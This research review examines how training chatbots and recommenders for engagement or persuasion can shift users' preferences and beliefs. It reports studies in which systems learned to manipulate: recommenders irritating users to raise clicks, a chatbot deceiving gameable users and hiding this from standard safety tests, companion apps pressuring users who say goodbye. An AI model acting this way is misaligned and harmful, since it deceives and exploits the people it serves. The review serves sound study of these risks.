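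Training a chatbot on recovery itself would be much harder. The trial produced one course of symptoms for each of 106 people, whereas Meta's model for predicting hearts was trained on a million conversations. Each patient's score also reflects dozens of conversations and everything else that happened that month, so it is very weak evidence about any single reply. People on the waiting list improved too, so a system rewarded for every recovery would be rewarded for some that would have happened without it. A developer could instead reward predicted recovery and check the results with regular trials, much as the researchers in Taipei used predicted mastery and an exam.

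### Loneliness and reliance

Far more people talk about their feelings to general chatbots than to Therabot. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also told some participants to discuss personal matters, told others to discuss impersonal ones, and let the rest choose their own topics.

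By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but spent slightly less time with other people. Every participant had the chatbot, so the study can't show whether it caused either change. Personal conversations left people a little lonelier than open-ended ones, but a little less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The two voices seemed to protect people from loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage disappeared among heavy users.

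The strongest pattern was that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people. Nobody assigned them to heavy use, so the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have turned to it more. Either way, the pattern is a warning for a company choosing what to optimise, because the users who raised engagement figures the most were on average doing worst.

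OpenAI began to treat emotional reliance as a safety problem later that year. In October 2025, it estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. Such signals are rare and hard to detect, and OpenAI warned that its estimates could change considerably as its methods improved.

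OpenAI worked with mental health clinicians to describe how ChatGPT should respond when somebody seems to be replacing other people with it. In OpenAI's example, a user says they would rather talk to the chatbot than to real people, and it replies warmly that it wants to add to the good things people give them, not replace those things. OpenAI then retrained GPT-5 to respond this way, and estimated that replies that broke the new guidelines became about 80% less common in ordinary use. In deliberately difficult conversations, 97% of the new model's replies passed an automated test, compared with 50% for the previous version of GPT-5.

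These figures describe the chatbot's replies, not the people who read them. A lonely user could get an ideal reply every evening and still stop calling friends. To measure the effect on users, OpenAI would have to randomly assign people to the old or new model and ask both groups about their lives some months later. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in the same month that it set its goal of 5% more daily users.

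### Liking now and wellbeing later

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that can separate a chatbot's immediate appeal from its later effects. Several of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks.

The researchers wanted to vary one trait, how strongly a chatbot tries to form a relationship with the user. A chatbot high in this trait jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, talks about itself and shows a personal interest in the user. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, that corresponds to this behaviour. They could then add this pattern to the model's activity, or subtract it, as the model wrote. A multiplier $\lambda$ set the strength, from −1 (cold and formal)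 through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (very warm). Users can't easily talk a model out of a change like this, though they can often talk it out of following written instructions.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths and asked them to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed personal and emotional matters or British politics. The table compares the warmer versions ($\lambda$ above 0) with the colder ones ($\lambda$ below 0). The first five rows are in points on a 0 to 100 scale.

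| What people reported | Warmer compared with colder |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How positive they felt just after a conversation, averaged over the month | +2.5 |
| How sad they felt when conversations ended, averaged over the month | +6.0 |
| How much they wanted AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
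| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

Over the month, people found the warm versions less engaging and the cold versions more engaging. Ratings of helpfulness didn't differ between the two at any stage. The null result for emotional health is unusually informative because the range of uncertainty runs only from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. A month with a warmer chatbot could have helped or harmed the average person only very slightly.

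Talking about feelings didn't help either. People who discussed emotional subjects with the chatbot ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suspect this reflects missing out on a benefit more than direct harm, because the emotional group did no worse than people who had used the chatbot only once, while the political group did better. The researchers recruited the single-use participants separately, so this comparison is less reliable than the others.

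Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. A smoker, for example, can crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern in each participant. Over the month, about 23% became sadder when conversations ended, even though they came to like the chatbot less. The warm versions produced one extra case for every 23 people compared with the cold versions, and one for every 11 when people also discussed emotional subjects.

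These results don't establish that participants were addicted. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access, and a person can be sorry to see a daily routine end without being dependent on it. Most participants showed no split between liking and wanting the chatbot, and in the largest group both increased together. Still, the warm versions made people want AI companionship more without measurably improving their lives, so the experiment is some evidence of an induced preference shift.

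The most appealing chatbot was only moderately warm. Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at around $\lambda = 0.5$, and people found the warmest version off-putting. Kirk and colleagues also had another language model rate 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The newer ones were more relationship-seeking, and the typical 2025 model was about as warm as Llama would be at $\lambda = 0.28$. The experiment doesn't show what caused this trend, but a company that trained on users' ratings could arrive at this level of warmth without anyone choosing it, because users would rate each step towards the peak more highly.

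OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would only partly solve this problem. Ratings from the twentieth conversation would exaggerate the appeal of warmth less than ratings from the first, but people still found the warmer versions more engaging. Mood after each conversation would also favour the warmer versions, and retention probably would too, because their users wanted more AI companionship in future. Of the measures in the table, only the two health scores gave a company no clear reason to prefer a warmer chatbot, and they took a month to collect.

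## Do these systems learn to manipulate without being told to?

When a chatbot becomes warmer because users rate warm replies highly, it influences people in a way that nobody designed. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on the definition, and philosophers haven't settled on one even for humans. In their survey, Carroll and colleagues describe four properties that definitions draw on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

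A video app might steer people into long series because viewers who have sat through six episodes tend to finish the rest even if they are bored. The app has an incentive to do this if it increases the app's reward in training. It has intent, in the paper's deliberately thin sense, if engineers can best understand it as planning to get viewers to finish the series. One sign would be that it stopped recommending series once people stopped finishing them. The steering is covert to the extent that viewers don't know how the app is trying to change their behaviour, and harmful if they would have been better off without it.

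Each property is hard to measure. A system may have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it, because it had too little data or training to discover how. Researchers have no agreed way to detect intent in a neural network. Almost every recommender system is covert in some sense, since few users know how one works. Judging harm requires a view about which changes in a person are bad. Influence alone can't be the test for manipulation, because a tutoring program that picks exercises is rewarded for changing what pupils believe, and would be useless if it didn't. Falsehood can't be the test either, since someone can manipulate you into not flying by telling you about real crashes.

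*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation more narrowly, as an AI system covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. It cites experiments by Shen and colleagues in which agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations, at least in the short term. Those agents already had hidden incentives, and it is less obvious that training for clicks or thumbs-ups alone could produce similar behaviour.

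### Why changing a user can pay

Suppose that a left-leaning reader clicks on 40% of the left-wing posts they see and 10% of the right-wing ones. A feed trained only to get the next click will show a left-wing post every time and get an average of 12 clicks from 30 posts. Suppose also that seeing ten right-wing posts would irritate this reader so much that they clicked on 75% of left-wing posts afterwards. A feed that started with those ten and then showed 20 left-wing posts would get an average of 16 clicks, 1 from the right-wing posts and 15 from the left-wing ones.

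Each of the ten irritating posts is a bad choice if only the next click counts. With these invented numbers, the plan is worthwhile only if the system gets credit for clicks over at least 19 posts. Reinforcement learning can give credit over that many posts, so researchers worry more about systems that plan over many steps.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) make the argument with causal diagrams in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. One path runs from a recommendation to a click and then to reward, as the designers intend. Another runs through the user's opinions, which a recommendation can change and which affect later clicks and reward. This second path gives the system an incentive to change opinions, even if its data contain only clicks.

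Better record-keeping doesn't remove the second path, which runs through users' opinions. In the paper's example, two students click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. Their logs are identical, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about national politics. Opinions therefore affect future clicks whether or not the system records them. Engineers could withhold users' past reactions from the system, but then it could not learn what works.

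Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for the danger that a recommender system will learn to manipulate its users, and they distinguish between the possibility of tampering and a system actually exploiting it. A system exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. This test is clear, but the comparison can be made only in a simulation.

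### Simulated recommenders

Kasirzadeh and Evans built their own simulation with a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source, and five invented users with different tastes. A learning algorithm makes 30 recommendations to one user at a time. They assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side makes people click more on their own side's posts, up to a limit of 75%.

The algorithm learned a version of the irritation strategy with every user except the centrist. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed them the other side's posts, even though few earned clicks. It then switched to posts they agreed with.

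Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model of polarization greatly simplified. In it, the click rate can nearly double within one session, a much larger change than any in the experiments with real political feeds. They wanted to know whether tampering would be an effective strategy, so they chose an algorithm that is guaranteed to approach the best possible strategy in a problem this small. The large neural networks behind commercial feeds have no such guarantee and might never find that strategy.

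Training a system only on immediate results may not be enough to prevent it from learning to manipulate. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate. Cooperating subtracts half a point from the current round and adds a full point to the next. A program trained to maximise only its current score should never cooperate, and ordinary training usually produced that result.

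The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. The reward stayed the same, but the programs often learned to cooperate, because copies that gave up reward in one round to improve the next had higher scores when they were compared. Cooperation in this game represents any behaviour that gives up reward now to change the situation later, such as irritating a reader.

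A company that A/B tests versions of a feed and launches the winner is running an outer loop of optimisation. Even if each version is optimised only for the next click, a company that compares them on retention will favour any that happen to change users in ways that bring them back. Carroll and colleagues raise the same possibility for ordinary retraining and tuning, though nobody has shown that it happens in a real company.

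Even without an outer loop, one standard algorithm with its weight on future reward set to zero cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three runs out of five, which an engineer who chose that setting would not expect. A program that usually cooperates has usually cooperated on the previous turn too, so it receives the high rewards that result from it while cooperating again, and credits them to the current choice.

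Krueger and his co-authors also built a toy news site. They assumed that showing people an article increases their interest in similar ones, and that people use the site less if its top article bores them. The outer loop made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but readers' interests also changed faster and further, and the audience usually shrank to a single type of reader. Rotating the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, largely fixed the problem in the cooperation game but didn't work well on the news site.

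In a paper on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues tested a penalty for moving simulated users away from "safe" preferences, defined as either the ones users started with or the ones they would have developed under random recommendations. They compared short-sighted recommenders and ones trained by reinforcement learning, each with and without the penalty. With it, users' preferences stayed significantly closer to both safe reference points. The method learns from data how preferences change, so a company could in principle use real logs to estimate a new system's effects before launch. It would still have to assume a model of how people choose, because logs don't record preferences directly.

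In all these simulations, the researchers designed users whose preferences could shift. The results show that learning algorithms can find and use ways to shift preferences if such ways exist. Other evidence is needed to show how far real people's preferences can be shifted.

### A chatbot trained on simulated thumbs-ups

A chatbot can gain from misleading someone without planning far ahead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small, already safety-trained model from Meta, on conversations with simulated users. After each round, they trained it towards the replies with the best ratings and away from those with the worst. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. The researchers prepared 128,000 opening situations in four settings, and each conversation lasted only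 one or two steps.

| Setting | What users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through personal problems | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Apparent success | To claim the booking had worked, or to put them off the trip |
| Advice on trying something risky | A good experience after going ahead | To play down the risks, so more users went ahead |
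| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

In these settings, a system can get better feedback by misleading or exploiting the person who gives it. The original chatbot behaved well in most of the settings, and training could discover better-rewarded behaviour only through random variation in its replies. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on.

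Most people seeking help with an addiction would presumably not reward a chatbot for recommending drugs, so the researchers reran the first setting and made only some of the users gameable, down to 2%. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

A simplified example shows why such a small minority matters. Suppose 98 of every 100 users approve only of sound advice, and the other two approve only of encouragement. A chatbot would get 98 approvals if it gave everyone sound advice and two if it encouraged everyone. If it could tell the users apart, it could give each of them the response they approve of and get all 100. The company would see its approval rate rise from 98% to 100%.

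In the experiment, the cues were in each user's description, which hinted that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The result held when the researchers removed the hint of gullibility but left other differences. A commercial chatbot that remembers earlier conversations would have plenty of cues. Paid annotators are harder to game, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply and can only exploit weaknesses that most annotators share.

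Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though they improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests. The other was to have GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming success but steered people away from the trip instead. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather, which a reader could easily mistake for concern.

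Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to identify the harmful models. When 2% of users were gameable, the model scored the same as it had before training. This makes sense if the tests never include users who trigger the harmful behaviour.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the situation, and often expressed a willingness to deceive people for their own benefit. The researchers draw no firm conclusion from this apparent evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces its answer.

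### How far the chatbot results reach

The experiment had no real users. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic because it assumes that a harmful action leads to a good experience, and they doubt that everyone seeking help with personal problems would reward encouragement. They rely more on the 2% result, which requires only a few people to give such feedback. They cite a 2024 user study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people. In that study, training on human ratings taught models to convince evaluators that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right.

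The models are also old and small by today's standards. The researchers repeated the main experiment with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest about three times the size of Llama 3 8B, and problematic behaviour increased there too. More capable models might recognise harmful requests more reliably, but they might also be better at working out which users are gameable, so we can't tell from this experiment whether newer models would behave better or worse.

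In a related experiment, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write product pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about the news. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the winning message. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

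The table gives the results for the second version. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50% would mean no gain. GPT-4o judged which messages were false or misleading.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | False or misleading before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
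| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's summary gives a more dramatic account, pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation. But the two sales figures come from different training methods, and the two election figures come from different models. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, come from the same model and training method.

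That last increase is large, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The increase for Qwen's sales pitches is about four in 1,024, and Llama's social media posts became both more accurate and more popular. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies, misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric still increased on average, but election disinformation did not.

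False claims can win in this setup because the audience sees only the messages. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. A real customer might check, or return the case. El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), although this doesn't show that they preferred it because of the false details. Overall, training for approval seems to make false statements more common in some conditions, by amounts that depend heavily on the model and the audience.

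### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Some companion apps already behave in ways that would raise an engagement score. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations with each app and said it was leaving after four exchanges. Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply used emotional pressure to keep the user there.

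| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five average 37.4%. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon or hinted at a secret, while others begged or described the character physically holding the user back. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, had no such replies.

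De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies work by having 1,161 people chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a polite farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. When the companion said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it said it existed only for them and begged them not to leave, they stayed 42 seconds.

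In the researchers' analysis, curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement, while enjoyment and guilt did not. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of these, the person repeated that they were leaving, but an app that measures engagement would count those messages as successes.

In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the begging and 43 after the hint of something more to say. If these answers predict behaviour, a company that tested its replies for retention would probably remove the begging but keep the hint.

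None of this shows where the behaviour came from. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether it arises from optimisation, developers' instructions or a by-product of fine-tuning. Carroll and colleagues point to another source, the training data, which includes novels and websites full of people manipulating each other. A reply in which a character grabs the user's arm reads like romantic fiction. De Freitas and colleagues also tested popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, whose creators may have wanted them to be clingy.

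Chai's developers had published a method for choosing the replies most likely to keep people talking, yet of the five apps that pressured users, Chai did so at the lowest rate. The system may have changed since then, and five apps are too few to establish a pattern, but the ranking does not support the idea that engagement training explains the differences between the apps.

### The evidence from real products

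The GPT-4o update is still the best evidence that training on feedback can cause this kind of behaviour in a real product, because OpenAI itself attributed the model's flattery partly to a reward based on users' ratings. Flattery fits the incentive property well, and in some conversations it was clearly harmful. It didn't require planning, since each flattering reply could get its own thumbs-up. It also wasn't very covert, at least to the many users who complained.

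The evidence from real products is much weaker for steering over many steps. Seven weeks of X's algorithm changed some users' political views, but there is no evidence that this change later increased engagement, or that the ranking would have been different if users' views could not change. By Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, the change could be purely a side effect. This distinction matters for what happens as the systems improve, though it may not matter to someone whose opinions have shifted. Better optimisation should make a strategy that increases engagement more effective, but it may make a side effect larger or smaller.

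Current methods may be too weak to find such strategies. Williams and colleagues tried training their chatbot over as many as ten steps, but found the process so unstable that it produced little more harm than training over one or two. Some recommender systems, such as YouTube's and Kuaishou's, already optimise over longer periods, but their published tests measured viewing and visits, which can't show whether users' preferences changed.

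## How hard is it to train a system for influence on purpose?

A developer could deliberately train a chatbot to change people's opinions by measuring those opinions before and after a conversation and rewarding the chatbot for the change. Whether this would work as well as training for hearts or clicks depends on what the existing systems needed and whether anyone can get the same things for beliefs and votes.

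### Ingredients and costs

Meta's training for hearts provides a convenient list, because Han and colleagues reported what they used.

| Ingredient | What Meta used for hearts | The equivalent for beliefs or votes |
|---|---|---|
| A labelled outcome | Whether the user left a heart | Survey answers before and after a conversation; nothing for individual votes |
| Enough data | 1 million examples, of which 100,000 had a heart | Tens of thousands of paid conversations |
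| A reward model | Llama 3 8B, retrained to predict a heart | The same model, retrained to predict a change of opinion |
| A generator | Llama 3 70B | The same model |
| A live test | At least 1 million prompts for each version | Another survey, or an election |

The reward model and the generator are easy to reuse for other goals. Meta lets people download the Llama models, and the training method works with any outcome a developer can express as a number.

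The computing is also cheap by industry standards. One round of training took 256 Nvidia H100 AI chips between one and two days. Those 6,100 to 12,300 chip-hours would cost roughly $18,000 to $37,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip. To train the chatbot to pursue hearts more strongly, the engineers raised one weight from 0.1 to 0.3.

The data would have been much harder for an outsider to get. At one heart per thousand replies, 100,000 hearts correspond to about 100 million replies. Meta had that many because it already ran a popular chatbot, and its users reacted without being paid. A developer who wants to know whether a conversation changed someone's mind about immigration usually has to ask them, and often has to pay them to answer.

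### Rewarding changes of opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments run from December 2024 to May 2025, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these participants' final ratings with those of a control group.

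They used 56,283 of the conversations to train a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that predicted at each point how far the person's opinion would move. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies to every message and sent the one predicted to move the person's opinion most. Chai had used the same method to keep people talking. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) anticipated the method, comparing it to hiring a team of speechwriters and picking the speech most likely to sway the audience.

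A simple model shows what this selection can achieve. Suppose that the drafts' real effects follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the reward model's scores, also normally distributed, correlate with those effects at $\rho$. Choosing the top-scoring draft out of $k$ then beats choosing at random by an average of

$$\text{gain} = \rho\,\sigma\,m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the average maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20. Even a mediocre reward model is useful if the drafts differ a lot, but a perfect one achieves nothing if they are all equally persuasive.

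The table compares this method with other ways of making a chatbot more persuasive. For scale, the average version in the experiments moved opinion by 9.4 points.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Reward model, with open Llama models | +2.3 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | +0.6 |
| Training Llama to imitate the most persuasive conversations | +0.3, not significant |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.3 |
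| Giving the model or reward model information about the person | +0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing in the model's original training | +1.6 |
| OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | +3.5 |

The reward model raised the effect of the smallest Llama model in the test from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and his co-authors conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems. However, a version of the much larger GPT-4o chose the small model's replies.

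Commercial models gained much less. The researchers suggest that these models' replies may be more alike, which would make $\sigma$ in the formula small. Selection is also a fairly weak use of a reward model. Meta went further by training its chatbot towards high-scoring replies, and these experiments don't show how much such training would add to persuasion.

The largest gain in the table came from an update to GPT-4o, and nothing suggests that OpenAI designed the update to win political arguments. It was probably the March version, which OpenAI restored after withdrawing the more flattering one in April. OpenAI hasn't explained which part of the update made the model more persuasive.

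Personal information helped only a little. The researchers gave some of the models each person's starting opinion and reasons, and in later experiments facts such as age and political party, but the gain never exceeded one point. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts this result with a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

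The labels were affordable. The group paid participants about £12 an hour in later experiments. At that rate, 56,283 15-minute sessions would cost about £170,000, which is several times the estimated cost of Meta's computing but a small amount for a national political campaign.

### The cost in accuracy

An automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to lower this share. The reward model lowered it by 2.2 percentage points for the Llama models. The instruction to use facts and evidence lowered it more. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

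False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. A Llama model told to make up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more, and a model that tries to make as many as possible may run out of true ones. Chatbots with the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training moved opinion by 15.9 points and made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of which were inaccurate.

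The reward model scored replies only for their effect on opinion. A developer could add a separate reward for accuracy, as Meta kept rewards for helpfulness and safety alongside its reward for hearts. These experiments didn't include one, so they don't show how much it would reduce persuasion.

### Debaters and canvassers

Much of this effort may be unnecessary, because current models are already very persuasive when simply told to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with several groups of people. The researchers told the models to argue with facts and evidence but gave them no special training. Participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text and were not told whether their partner was human.

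| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them returned to practise against the AI that had beaten them and to see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but any improvement in their persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

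The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. A developer therefore doesn't need to train a model to be unusually good at rhetoric, because every commercial chatbot already produces text quickly.

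Participants were poor at detecting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether participants thought the persuader had lied (0.05). A developer who relied on user complaints to detect false claims would miss most of them.

A final experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After their conversation, each participant decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3p more than that same comparison group.

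That is more than three times the canvassers' effect, although the ratio is uncertain because their true effect could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The canvassers may also have been less persuasive when typing, because they had learned to persuade face to face. And giving away part of an unexpected pound is a much smaller decision than signing up for a monthly payment.

Donations are a more practical training target than opinions. A charity can record each donation within minutes and match it to a conversation, much as an online shop does with orders. The same is true of petition signatures, so a campaign could train on either action without running a survey.

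### Effects that fade

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants about the same issues again. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. People from the donation experiment also received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after that experiment, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants donated.

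A system rewarded for same-day changes of opinion would therefore get most of its reward for changes that don't last. The 2025 experiments measured the decline earlier, after a month, and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained. The immediate change is a proxy for lasting belief, and nobody has shown that the replies with the largest immediate effect are also the ones people remember.

Rewarding lasting change directly would be slow and expensive. Every label would take months to arrive, whereas Han and colleagues were considering a gap of only a week or two when they warned about slow signals. The signal would also be much weaker. If people's answers vary as much at the follow-up as on the day, detecting an effect of 1.9 points takes about 46 times as many people as detecting one of 12.9 points. Over ten months, news, work and family arguments will also affect what people think about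 immigration.

Training a system to win votes is harder still, because ballots are secret and a campaign can't log which conversations won it a vote. It can randomly assign whole voting districts and compare their published results, but that gives only one number per district per election. In the United States, public records show who voted, though not for whom, so turnout is a more practical target than vote choice. Hackenburg and colleagues note that text conversations between volunteers and voters already measurably affect voters' behaviour.

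A campaign could ask people how they intend to vote, as researchers have done in experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland. But a chatbot trained to change people's answers might win few votes, because those people may not act differently. Earlier work that Hackenburg's group cites found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be uncorrelated, and that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

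Companies could try to infer beliefs from what users type, which would avoid both surveys and delays. But someone who writes "good point" may have changed their mind, or may just be polite or want to end the argument. A system rewarded for such messages could learn to elicit polite agreement, much as Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye.

### Keeping the reward model up to date

Nie and colleagues also had to keep retraining the reward models for Meta's AI characters, which required fresh judgements every month or so. Retraining on each new batch of conversations raised the models' accuracy on that batch from 50–55% to 63–67%. A system trained to influence political beliefs would need another round of surveys for each update, and arguments about a budget or a war may go out of date even faster than conversations with a fictional character.

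The reward model for persuasion lasted somewhat better. It was trained on conversations from the first of the 2025 experiments and still improved commercial models in the third, though by only 0.8 points. All three experiments took place within six months, which is too short to show whether it would still work after a change of government.

### People who can look away

All of these experiments used paid participants. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) argue that most research ignores half the problem, which is whether voters receive a message in the first place. They tested chatbots that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on more than 10,000 people across two surveys. The chatbots were about as persuasive as a teacher's three-minute video appeal in the first survey and as video adverts from real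 campaigns in the second.

Chen and colleagues then added the cost of getting people's attention and estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But a campaign can easily buy more advertising, whereas getting millions of voters to talk politics with a chatbot is much harder. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots were not yet a substantially greater threat than existing methods.

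They probably underestimated what a chatbot can do once people are listening. Their instructions came from training materials for canvassers and emphasised listening and building rapport. In the 2025 experiments, instructions based on a similar canvassing technique worked less well than telling the model to be persuasive. Their chatbots also wrote fewer than 300 words in a typical conversation, about as many as the 2026 models wrote in one reply.

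But many people would avoid a quarter of an hour of dense political argument if nobody were paying them. Participants in the 2025 experiments could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, yet they averaged seven, so at least some were interested enough to continue. They had all chosen to take a survey, though, and people who ignore surveys may also ignore political chatbots.

Unlike a political campaign, a company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to buy attention. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to these products every week, sometimes about politics. But they come with their own questions, and might leave if the chatbot kept adding political arguments to unrelated answers. None of the experiments measured how much a chatbot could influence people through occasional remarks over many months.

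### Is a new label enough?

This evidence could mean that systems built for engagement need only a new training label to work on beliefs. It may instead mean that these systems work because clicks provide plentiful, immediate labels, which beliefs can't.

Plentiful data doesn't seem to be essential for training a model to shift opinions measured on the same day. About 56,000 labels, roughly an eighteenth of the number Meta used for heart reactions, were enough to make a small model about 50% more persuasive. The labels cost more than clicks would have, but not prohibitively so. Heart reactions are scarce too, whereas everyone who completes a survey gives a graded answer.

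Training improved commercial models by only 0.6 points, much less than better instructions did, so someone with access to a leading model would currently gain more from writing a good prompt than from collecting labels. Training might matter more for an organisation that has to use a small open model, or that has already found the best instructions and wants a further advantage.

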